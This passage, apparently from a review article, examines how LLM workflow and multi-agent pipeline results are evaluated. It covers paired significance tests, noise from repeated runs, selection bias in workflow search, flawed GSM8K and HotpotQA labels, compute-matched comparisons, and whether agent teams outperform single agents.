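$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

By the usual convention, a lead is statistically significant if two equally good methods would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The table compares AFlow's leads over MultiPersona, the best hand-built method on these benchmarks, with the smallest leads that would be significant.

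| Benchmark | AFlow's lead | Lead needed, different questions | Lead needed, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| HotpotQA | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| MATH | 5.4 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

None of the three leads is significant by the stricter standard in the third column. But the last column, which uses a rule of thumb, is more suitable because AFlow and MultiPersona answered the same questions.

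### Comparing answers question by question

When two methods answer the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set affects both, and much of this effect cancels in the difference between their scores. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the methods on each question.

Suppose AFlow and MultiPersona had these results on the 494 MATH problems. The totals match their published scores, but the split is invented.

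| | MultiPersona right | MultiPersona wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AFlow right | 210 | 68 |
| AFlow wrong | 41 | 175 |

On 385 problems the two methods do equally well or equally badly. Only the other 109 help to decide which is better, and AFlow wins 68 of those. If *b* is the share of questions that only the first method gets right and *c* the share that only the second gets right, the standard error of the difference is

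$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here that is 2.1 points, compared with 3.2 for the unpaired formula, and the lead is clearly significant.

The real split can't be recovered from average scores, and Zhang and colleagues' table has only averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found, from comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one of the scores. The last column of the first table applies this rule. It may overestimate the standard error here, since two workflows built on the same GPT-4o-mini probably share more mistakes than two different models do.

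The leads on HotpotQA and MATH pass this test, so they are probably not just luck. MultiPersona has the highest score of six hand-built methods on each benchmark, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck, so comparing AFlow with MultiPersona tends to understate AFlow's lead slightly. The test does not show whether the leads come from better reasoning, from Python or from answer format.

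The GSM8K lead is seven or eight questions out of 1,055. It would be significant only if the two methods disagreed on no more than about 14 questions, which would mean they made nearly all the same mistakes. By Wang's rule, a true lead of 0.7 points would need about 4,800 questions to have an even chance of being significant, and GSM8K's whole test set has 1,319. A2Flow's leads over AFlow on GSM8K and HotpotQA are even smaller.

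The problem is worse on HumanEval, another of the six benchmarks in the average. About 131 of its 164 problems are in the test set, so AFlow's 3.1-point lead over self-consistency comes to four problems.

Gaps of this size are common in work on prompting. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Vaugrante and colleagues re-evaluated several advanced prompting techniques and found mostly no significant differences from the baselines.

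### What three repeated runs measure

Zhang and colleagues averaged three test runs, as many papers do, and it is tempting to treat the spread between runs as the margin of error. Wang explains why this is a mistake. If *A* is a method's score on a question *x*, its variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid x)\big]$$

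Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Three runs on the same 494 problems measure only prediction noise. At temperature 0, a workflow may give almost identical answers in every run, in which case the spread between runs will be close to zero, but the standard error from the choice of problems is still 2.2 points.

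Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With one sampled answer per question at temperature 1, the variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 is data noise and 1/6 is prediction noise. Averaging three runs shrinks the prediction noise and brings the total down to about 0.14. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it is data noise, which more runs cannot reduce.

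Repeated sampling can therefore be very useful at ordinary temperatures. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, Wang found that the standard error from data noise in paired comparisons was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Averaging many answers per problem would then cut the total standard error by more than half and lower the smallest detectable lead on a set like AFlow's from 4.4 points to about 2.

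Neither kind of noise includes variation from the search itself. A second AFlow search could find a different workflow, and testing the first workflow three times doesn't show how good the second would be. This may partly explain why AFlow's HotpotQA scores varied so much in Yuan and colleagues' rerun.

Evaluators' choices, such as how to word prompts and which model to use as a judge, also add noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing, who analyzed such variation and found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Sampling error is too small to explain why direct-prompting scores on GSM8K differ by more than five points between papers.

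### Picking the best of 20

A workflow can get the highest validation score by being good or by being lucky, and luck usually accounts for part of the score.

Suppose a search tries 20 workflows, all with a true accuracy of 52%, and scores each one on its own random set of 119 questions. That is about the number AFlow used for validation in its MATH search. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about

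$$52 + 1.87 \times 4.6 \approx 60.6$$

The search would appear to have gained more than eight points, although no workflow was better than any other.

AFlow reduces this effect by scoring every workflow on the same questions. If the 119 questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Only the noise that differs between workflows can decide the winner. If the errors in the workflows' scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the winner's expected advantage over the average candidate is

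$$1.87 \times 4.6 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

This is about 6 points for a correlation of 0.5, 4 points for 0.8 and 2 points for 0.95.

In the published log of AFlow's MATH search, the round-2 workflow was the first to run Python code. It and its working descendants up to round 18 make up 13 workflows, whose scores have a mean of 52.1% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If all 13 were equally good and the spread were only noise, the best should score about 3.1 points above the mean. The winner, from round 5, scored 3.0 points above it. In round 9, the optimizer made an edit with the same description to the same parent, and the resulting workflow got 320 of 595 answers right, compared with 328 for the winner. AFlow's choice of the round-5 workflow over its close relatives may therefore have been mostly luck.

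The published test score is still fair, because the test questions played no part in the choice and luck on the validation questions doesn't carry over to them. In this case, the winner's gain didn't shrink. It beat the blank template by 6.4 points on the validation questions, and AFlow beat direct prompting by 7.6 points on the test questions.

The protection disappears if anyone uses test scores to choose a workflow, a prompt or a stopping point. With 20 equally good workflows and a correlation of 0.5, picking the one with the highest GSM8K test score would add about a point, which is more than AFlow's lead on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues select workflows by validation score, but they also plot test scores over the rounds of their GSM8K searches, in what they call "highest performance curves". The test curve is inflated by this kind of selection if it shows the best test score so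 far, but not if it shows the test score of the workflow with the best validation score.

### Wrong labels and leaked questions in GSM8K

A significant lead on a benchmark is less informative if the questions are flawed. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 older benchmarks by giving each question to several strong models and reading every question that at least one of them got wrong. They rejected one GSM8K problem that describes ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls".

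They removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions as badly written and corrected the answer to another. These 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although their text gives the error rate as 5%. The project's dataset page on Hugging Face now lists 29 removed and one corrected. These counts are lower bounds because the method misses a bad question if every model gives the reference answer.

A model can still get a flawed question right by guessing what the writer meant, which is how models score above 91% on a test where about 9% of the questions are flawed. But on most of the 15 benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues attribute more than half of the models' failures to flawed questions. If that holds for AFlow on GSM8K, fewer than 35 of its roughly 69 errors are real mistakes.

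Cleaning the questions can also change the gaps between models. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on small models, includes scores on GSM8K and on GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the test set. Ouro 2.6B's score rises from 82.3 on the original to 85.3 on the cleaned version, and Qwen3.5 4B's rises from 80.9 to 82.0, so the gap grows from 1.4 points to 3.3.

Models may also have seen the benchmark questions in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested this with GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to drop more. Most of the strongest models had only small drops, and all the models could still solve many of the new problems.

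Leakage is less of a problem for comparing workflows than for comparing models, because every method in AFlow's table uses the same model, GPT-4o-mini. It could still hide a real difference between workflows, because if the model has memorized an answer, a single call will produce it and a pipeline can't improve on that.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant facts

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. All 25 models tended to do worse on the new versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

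Długosz and colleagues repeated the test with 20 of these models. The 5,000 new versions come from only 100 original questions, and a model that can't solve one of those questions will probably fail on most of its 50 versions. Treating the versions as 5,000 independent results therefore makes the test look far more precise than it is. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, scores changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. Adjusting for that removed the effect in half of the remaining cases, so some models may have had trouble with the harder arithmetic rather than with unfamiliar questions.

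The effect also depended on the prompt. For five of the eight models, it was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompts, two of which asked for Python code. Likewise, a workflow's gain measured with one prompt may not hold with another.

The most dramatic result in GSM-Symbolic was that adding an irrelevant fact to each question cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, found a similar drop at first. But many of the "irrelevant" facts could reasonably change the answer. For example, a question about basketball points added that three of the baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. After GPT-5.5 removed the ambiguous cases, the drop was between 0 and 2 percentage points and not statistically different from zero.

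Only 117 of 945 questions passed that filter, too few for the rerun to rule out a small effect. A second model judging the same questions kept 36% instead of 12%, which shows how hard it is to decide what counts as irrelevant. But the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either filter, and the original result no longer looks like good evidence that current models fail at this kind of reasoning.

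### What HotpotQA leaves untested

HotpotQA has more serious labelling problems. Of 250 questions in Vendrow and colleagues' sample, the dataset page lists 67 as removed and 89 as having revised answers, while only 94 kept their original question and answer. Many of the revisions add acceptable answers rather than correct a mistake, because a question about a person's occupation or nationality often has several. When only the original answer is accepted, a method can lose points for a correct answer, and a search can gain points by selecting workflows that match the question writers' preferred phrasing.

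The questions also need fewer hops than they seem to. One asks what occupation Eugeniusz Bodo and Chris Buck shared. A model that reads only the paragraph on Buck can guess from the one or two occupations it finds there. Another asks for the birth year of the person who created the record label Merciful Release. If the paragraph about that person also mentions the label, the model can skip the first hop. In 2019, Min and colleagues reached an F1 of about 67 on the distractor version with a model that read each paragraph separately and never combined them.

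Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* that modern models can answer many HotpotQA questions without tools. The ZEBRA pipeline receives no Wikipedia text, yet it had an average F1 of about 0.44 when Hamri and Talgam-Cohen scored its last answer. A good score on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline can combine information from two documents.

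The distractor version of the benchmark includes the right paragraphs in the prompt, so results on it don't show how well a pipeline searches. The evidence stage only has to choose among ten paragraphs. It never has to write a query, detect that the results are useless and try another one. Otani and colleagues do test search, by having their systems query Wikipedia. The search tool returns ten documents in their main experiments and only one in a harder condition. A planner that performs well with ten supplied paragraphs could easily fail in the harder condition.

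### The part of MATH that workflow papers use

AFlow uses 617 MATH problems, all from the hardest level, and several later workflow papers use the same set. The problems cover counting and probability, number theory, prealgebra and precalculus, but not algebra, intermediate algebra or geometry.

Hard problems are a good choice because they give a pipeline more errors to fix, but the results can't be compared with ordinary MATH scores. AFlow's 56.2% doesn't mean it would solve 56.2% of the full benchmark, and a workflow that does well on these four subjects might not help with a geometry proof or diagram. The test set is also small, so a lead has to be several points to mean much.

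### Current scores

Recent models leave little room for improvement on GSM8K. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang and colleagues tested single chain-of-thought calls on unaltered GSM8K questions in 2026. Two models that are not among the strongest, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 mini, solved 94.0% and 93.2%, about the same as AFlow with GPT-4o-mini (93.5%). In November 2026, LLM Reference listed a developer-reported score of 96.1% for PrismML's compressed 27-billion-parameter model.

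A model with 96% accuracy gets about 42 of the 1,055 test questions wrong. If half of those questions are flawed, only 21 of the errors are real mistakes. A pipeline that fixed a third of them would be a clear improvement, but its score would rise by only 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance on this test.

HotpotQA scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. With distracting text added to the questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 87.1% in *Are Tools All We Need?*, which counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference phrase. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 61.0% in Cai and colleagues' experiments, which required an exact match with the reference answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the newer model, so most of the difference probably comes from the scoring rather than reading ability. This makes it hard to tell how much higher HotpotQA scores could go.

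Leading models were already scoring close to the maximum on MATH before 2026. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) described them as near-perfect on both GSM8K and MATH when announcing FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, and in January 2025 Vendrow and colleagues put scores on both older benchmarks above 90%. Models have since been used in research mathematics. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. A gain of a few points on MATH's high-school competition problems therefore reveals little about such models.

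A model with a high average score can still be unreliable. Kelly and colleagues tested current models on elementary tasks, many of them involving images. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. But when a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. The test included only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so everyday questions should cause fewer failures.

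Pipelines might be more useful than average scores suggest when the same question has to be answered correctly every time. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will be right four times in a row only 66% of the time. A majority vote over five independent answers is right about 99% of the time, and four such votes in a row are all right 97% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. The score tables for workflows don't measure this kind of consistency, and they hardly could at temperature 0, where a model's answers vary little between runs.

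### What a sound comparison would report

Some of these problems are easy to fix. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired comparisons, related questions and multiple tests, and every method in it is decades old. For a comparison between two workflows, or between a workflow and a simple prompt, a good report would include:

- the exact test questions, the number of them and the version of the benchmark, including whether the prompt supplies the paragraphs for HotpotQA
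- the full prompts, the code that extracts answers and the raw outputs, with the same model and the same format instructions for every method
- the result for each question, so that readers can run paired tests
- the difference between the methods with its standard error and 95% interval, calculated by group when several questions share a template or a passage
- the temperature and the number of runs, with the spread between runs shown separately from the uncertainty due to the choice of questions
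- results from several independent searches, including the ones that failed
- the number of workflows the search tried, the winner's validation score, and a test score that nobody used to choose it
- a correction for multiple comparisons when the report tests many methods or benchmarks
- the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, worked out before the experiment
- scores on cleaned questions, and for HotpotQA also scores with no paragraphs and with only one
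- the tokens, calls and dollars that each method used per question

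## Experiments that hold compute equal

BayesFlow's HotpotQA workflow makes 12 model calls and produces about 17 completions per question. If it outscores a single chain of thought, the gain may come from its roles, from having 17 attempts instead of one, or both. A vote over 17 ordinary samples would have the same number of attempts without any roles. Experiments can control for this by giving both systems equal compute, but the result can depend on how compute is measured.

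### Calls, tokens and dollars

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, made this case early. They measure a budget in queries, tokens or money, and count every sampled completion as a query. With $n_I$ input tokens and $n_O$ output tokens, the price is

$$c = \alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the provider's rates. If one call returns several completions, the prompt counts once and each completion counts separately.

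Suppose a HotpotQA question and its ten paragraphs take 1,300 tokens and each completion adds 100. BayesFlow's workflow puts the full problem in all 12 prompts, so it uses at least 12 × 1,300 + 17 × 100 = 17,300 tokens. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, those tokens cost as much as 22,400 input tokens. The table shows how many samples self-consistency could take on the same budget.

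| What the comparison matches | All samples from one call | One call per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 17 | 17 |
| Output tokens | 17 | 17 |
| Price | 52 | 13 |
| All tokens | 160 | 12 |

The same pipeline could be compared with a vote over 12 samples or over 160. Matching only the number of calls would set no limit.

Another option is to match reasoning tokens, the ones a model writes before its final answer. That leaves out the prompts, so the compute the pipeline uses to process the same ten paragraphs 12 times isn't counted. Matching dollars covers everything a user pays for, but prices change. A study that only adds up spending afterwards, as Jwalapuram and colleagues did in their 2026 audit of six automatic frameworks, hasn't held spending equal.

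### Self-consistency on the same budget

Wang and colleagues mainly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed each method about 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency took 20 samples, a debate with six participants and three rounds used 18 queries, and Reflexion, in which the model reflects on each attempt before trying again, used up to 19 queries.

Self-consistency beat both on GSM8K, MATH and two other benchmarks, and roughly matched them on HotpotQA. The debate's first six queries are identical to self-consistency, since no participant has seen another's answer yet. From the second round on, accuracy rose more slowly than with independent samples, even though the prompts kept getting longer. The answers also became less varied with each round, so the participants may have been adopting each other's mistakes.

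The exceptions were HotpotQA and Game of 24. On HotpotQA, a vote over Plan-and-Solve samples beat a vote over ordinary chains of thought, so planning seems to have helped. In Game of 24, the solver has to reach 24 using four given numbers. Tree of Thoughts, which explores partial solutions and asks the model which ones to continue, won by a wide margin with GPT-4 even after Wang and colleagues accounted for the compute it used. The simpler methods had stopped improving early, so a larger budget couldn't help them. With GPT-3.5, however, Tree of Thoughts lost to self-consistency by a considerable margin.

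The result of a compute-matched comparison at one budget may not hold at another. Once voting reliably returns the model's most frequent answer, more samples don't change the result, and a method that searches differently can overtake voting.

### Multi-hop questions under a cap on reasoning

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single call with five pipelines on FRAMES, a set of multi-hop general-knowledge questions, and on the four-hop questions from MuSiQue. It tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro under six caps, from 100 to 10,000 reasoning tokens per question. The single call could use all the tokens, while each pipeline divided them among its workers. The published prompts contain the question but no documents, so the models had to supply the facts from memory.

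The sequential pipeline is the closest to a single chain of thought. A planner splits the question into steps, one call works on each step, and a last call assembles the answer. The debate has two calls that answer and then criticise each other. "Parallel roles" sends the question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. The ensemble uses a judge to pick one of several answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and both benchmarks.

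| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single call | Sequential | Debate | Parallel roles | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

The fifth pipeline, which works on subtasks in parallel, never averaged above 39.9%.

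The single call has the best average at every cap except 100 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for reasoning. At 10,000 tokens its lead nearly disappears. But the caps are only upper limits, and a single call tends to stop long before it reaches a high one. Under the highest cap, Qwen3 used about 1,300 reasoning tokens per FRAMES question in a single call, 4,100 in the debate and 5,600 in the ensemble. Most of the pipelines caught up while using several times as many reasoning tokens.

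The 500-token cap gives a cleaner comparison for the two open-weight models, because every system used most of its allowance. At that cap, the single call averaged 32.5% and the best pipeline, the sequential one, averaged 29.4%.

Tran and Kiela's confidence intervals look too narrow to settle which differences are real. For Qwen3's single call on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, they give an interval of 26.0 to 27.1%, but the standard formula gives about 23.5 to 28.5% for 1,175 questions. They also report how many questions only one system answered correctly, so a paired test is possible. In the same setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 questions right only in the single call and 72 only in the sequential pipeline. For Qwen3 the counts were 96 and 60. The single call therefore leads by 4.4 points with Gemini and 3.1 points with Qwen3, with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.1, and both leads are statistically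 significant.

The models' reasoning text suggests how the two systems fail. Gemini's sequential pipeline covered about twice as many people, places and other entities in its reasoning as its single call did. This sometimes turned up an answer that was missing from the single call's reasoning, but it also led the pipeline away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the single call got right, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but was lost before the final step.

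### Where the pipelines did better

The clearest exceptions involve Gemini. On FRAMES with a 100-token cap, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% in the sequential pipeline and 36.8% in a single call. However, Google treats the cap as a guide rather than a hard limit. On MuSiQue at the same setting, the pipeline used a recorded 320 reasoning tokens and the single call used 84, so that comparison did not hold compute equal.

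The debate's success with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is harder to dismiss. At 5,000 tokens it scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the plain single call. The single call reached 45.5% when Tran and Kiela told it to consider several interpretations before answering, so much of the debate's lead may come from getting Gemini to think for longer. Tran and Kiela say the single agent was best or tied for best at every cap above 100 tokens, but this probably holds only if the version with the extra instruction also counts as the single agent.

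The pipelines were also fairly basic. The debaters shared their answers without their reasoning, which left the critics little to examine. No pipeline used a plain vote, so it remains unclear whether one long chain of thought would beat self-consistency with the same number of reasoning tokens.

### The argument from the data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to outperform the pipeline. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a pipeline's calls pass on. The argument has four premises.

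1. The messages come from the context alone, perhaps with some randomness. Someone who already has *C* can learn nothing more about *Y* from *M*.
2. Processing can't create information. If *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, then $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$. This is the data processing inequality.
3. Anyone with the full context can imitate the pipeline by producing the same messages and then applying the same rule to them. The lowest achievable error rate from the context is therefore no higher than from the messages, or $P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$.
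4. The single agent uses its context perfectly.

The first three premises establish what an ideal reader of the context could do. Only the fourth turns this into a prediction about a language model, and real models don't satisfy it. They can overlook a sentence in the middle of a long prompt or follow a misleading one. On the Mother Love Bone question, an extractor's note that Andrew Wood sang in Malfunkshun adds no information to the ten paragraphs, but it could still help a model that missed the relevant sentence.

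A similar problem arises even with short prompts, because the theorem covers information but not the work of extracting it. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so the message "83 × 97" adds no information, but it saves the reader a good deal of arithmetic. Chain of thought works in much the same way, since the written steps follow from the question and the model but still make the answer easier to produce. The inequality therefore can't show which system does better with 1,000 tokens, because imitating a pipeline also takes tokens and the proof doesn't limit how many are used.

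The first premise fails when a pipeline uses information from outside the single agent's context. For example, one of its calls might search the web or use a different model with knowledge that the single agent's model lacks. The theorem applies again if the single agent gets the same search results, but a different model's knowledge is harder to supply.

Tran and Kiela model imperfect context use by replacing $C$ with a degraded version $\tilde{C}$. The inequality still guarantees $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$, but not $I(Y;\tilde{C}) \ge I(Y;M)$. If the context is degraded enough, the pipeline's messages could be more useful than the single agent's degraded context.

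They tested this with Qwen3 on MuSiQue, with reasoning capped at 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70%, the sequential pipeline was clearly better. Masking tokens produced a similar crossover, but deleting them did not, and the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

These tests damaged the model's own reasoning text just before it answered, but left the question intact. A sequential pipeline may handle this better because each step writes a fresh result for the next one. That makes the experiment a reasonable test of the theory but a poor substitute for testing on long documents, where the problem is in the input.

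### A whole workflow inside one conversation

Another way to test the value of separate calls is to keep the roles and remove the separation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* does this by running an entire workflow as one conversation. The paper's proof that a conversation can stand in for separate agents assumes, among other things, deterministic tools and shared randomness. Both set-ups then draw the next message from the same distribution,

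$$b(\cdot \mid p_{i_t}, h_{t-1})$$

where *b* is the shared model, $p_{i_t}$ is the prompt of the role that acts at step *t*, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history visible to it.

In the proof, each role in the conversation receives exactly what its separate call would have received. In the experiments, however, the program added each role prompt to the end of one growing conversation, so later roles also received all the earlier prompts and answers. For example, AFlow's published HotpotQA workflow starts with three independent answers. In a single conversation, the model would write the second answer with the first in its context, and the third with both.

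The table compares the two ways of running workflows with GPT-4o-mini. OneFlow, the paper's own search, maximises $\alpha P - \beta C$, where *P* is performance, *C* is cost, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. This favours workflows with fewer calls and longer prompts.

| Workflow and benchmark | Separate calls | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AFlow, GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| AFlow, HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 |
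| AFlow, MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| OneFlow, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| OneFlow, HotpotQA | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| OneFlow, MATH | 53.4 | 54.1 |

According to the paper's summary, one conversation matches or slightly exceeds separate calls. This describes OneFlow's results better than AFlow's, which fell by 3.7 points on HotpotQA and two points on DROP. Most of the differences are small enough to be chance, but the HotpotQA drop is probably real if the test set had about 800 questions. A plausible cause is that the calls were no longer independent, although this AFlow search was a new run and may have found a different workflow from the published one.

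OneFlow's score and cost ($0.278) on HotpotQA were identical in both set-ups, probably because the search settled on a workflow with just one LLM call rather than because the simulation was perfect. If so, a single well-chosen prompt scored 1.4 points higher than AFlow's pipeline.

Using one conversation can also be cheaper. A language model can store its intermediate calculations for earlier text in a key-value cache, so it processes only the new text at each step. Separate calls with different prompts often have to process the shared material again. In theory, moving to one conversation cuts the cost of AFlow's HotpotQA workflow from $1.44 to $0.53.

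For GPT-4o-mini, though, that saving is simulated. The researchers couldn't control OpenAI's cache, so they counted the tokens in the final conversation once and calculated an ideal price. They did measure real runs with the open-weight Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval. AFlow's average time per problem fell only slightly, from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds. OneFlow's rose from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds, and it completed about 31% fewer problems per second. Accuracy held steady or improved in both cases, but these runs don't show a large gain in speed.

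### Falling returns as the single agent improves

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. Its tasks require many rounds of interaction with tools or an environment, so they don't include GSM8K, HotpotQA or MATH. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

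The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. In a centralized team, one agent directs the others. The agents in a decentralized team debate, and a hybrid team combines direction with debate. The table shows the preprint's average success rates in percent.

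| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralized) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralized) |

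Kim and colleagues conclude that teams tend to help when the single agent is weak and to hurt when it already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The table fits this loosely, since nearly all of the contrast comes from Finance Agent and PlanCraft, and Workbench shows the opposite pattern.

Those two benchmarks also differ in how easily the work can be divided. In a financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting a wall in PlanCraft requires finding the recipe, moving the materials and crafting, in that order. A team wasted effort by having one agent find the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see. The single agent's score may partly be a proxy for this difference.

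### How firm the 45% threshold is

The threshold comes from a regression that predicts a system's success rate. In that regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where *P* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression reaches zero at *P* ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The average single-agent rate was already 46.6%, so a point above the average should be slightly higher than 45%.

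The uncertainty in the first coefficient is the more serious problem. Its plausible values range from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient were exact, the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The second coefficient, which represents the falling returns, also loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for there being only six benchmarks. The tendency of every kind of system to do better where a single agent does better remains significant, but this doesn't show that teams add less there. Kim and colleagues also report that architectures that let errors spread lose more as the single agent's score rises. This effect remains significant and is closer to their claim.

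In a validation test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help or hurt in 15 of 16 cases (94%). But each success rate came from only 20 tasks, so the typical margin of error was about ±20 percentage points. The published version presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an architecture, not a universal principle, which seems about right.

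It's also unclear how closely the study matched compute. The preprint reports the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every architecture. But centralized teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, even though they succeeded about as often (46.3% against 46.6%). They must have used about three times as many tokens of some kind, perhaps in repeated prompts and messages. The extra tokens make the teams' losses more convincing, but they could also help explain the teams' gains on Finance Agent.

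### A test with users in the loop

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (October 2026) applied the 45% rule to customer service. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and has to follow a written company policy. The airline and retail tasks involve changing bookings and orders. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has to take actions, such as changing a phone setting.

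Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a centralized team built from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a database agent used the tools, and an adviser interpreted the policy. Each team could use up to four times the completion tokens that the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile). They left input tokens out of the limit because a single agent in their pilot read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so counting them would mostly have penalised the team for duplicated prompts.

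The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task type that passed the researchers' basic technical checks, and it tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. Running out of tokens accounted for much of this loss, so the researchers also removed the limit for the three combinations in which the single agent scored below 45%. On these three, they also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed its actions in one context, with the same limit as the team. The table gives success rates in percent.

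| Model and task type | Single agent | Single agent with planning | Team, limited | Team, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 44.0 |

The rule predicts that teams should help in the two telecom cases, but the limited teams lost by 22 and 13 points. Without a limit, the Gemini team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The airline case is too close to 45% to test the rule clearly. When Yang and Shi switched to the benchmark's default customer simulator in that case, the team led the single agent by 10 points, mostly because the single agent did worse. The choice of simulated user may therefore matter as much as the choice of architecture.

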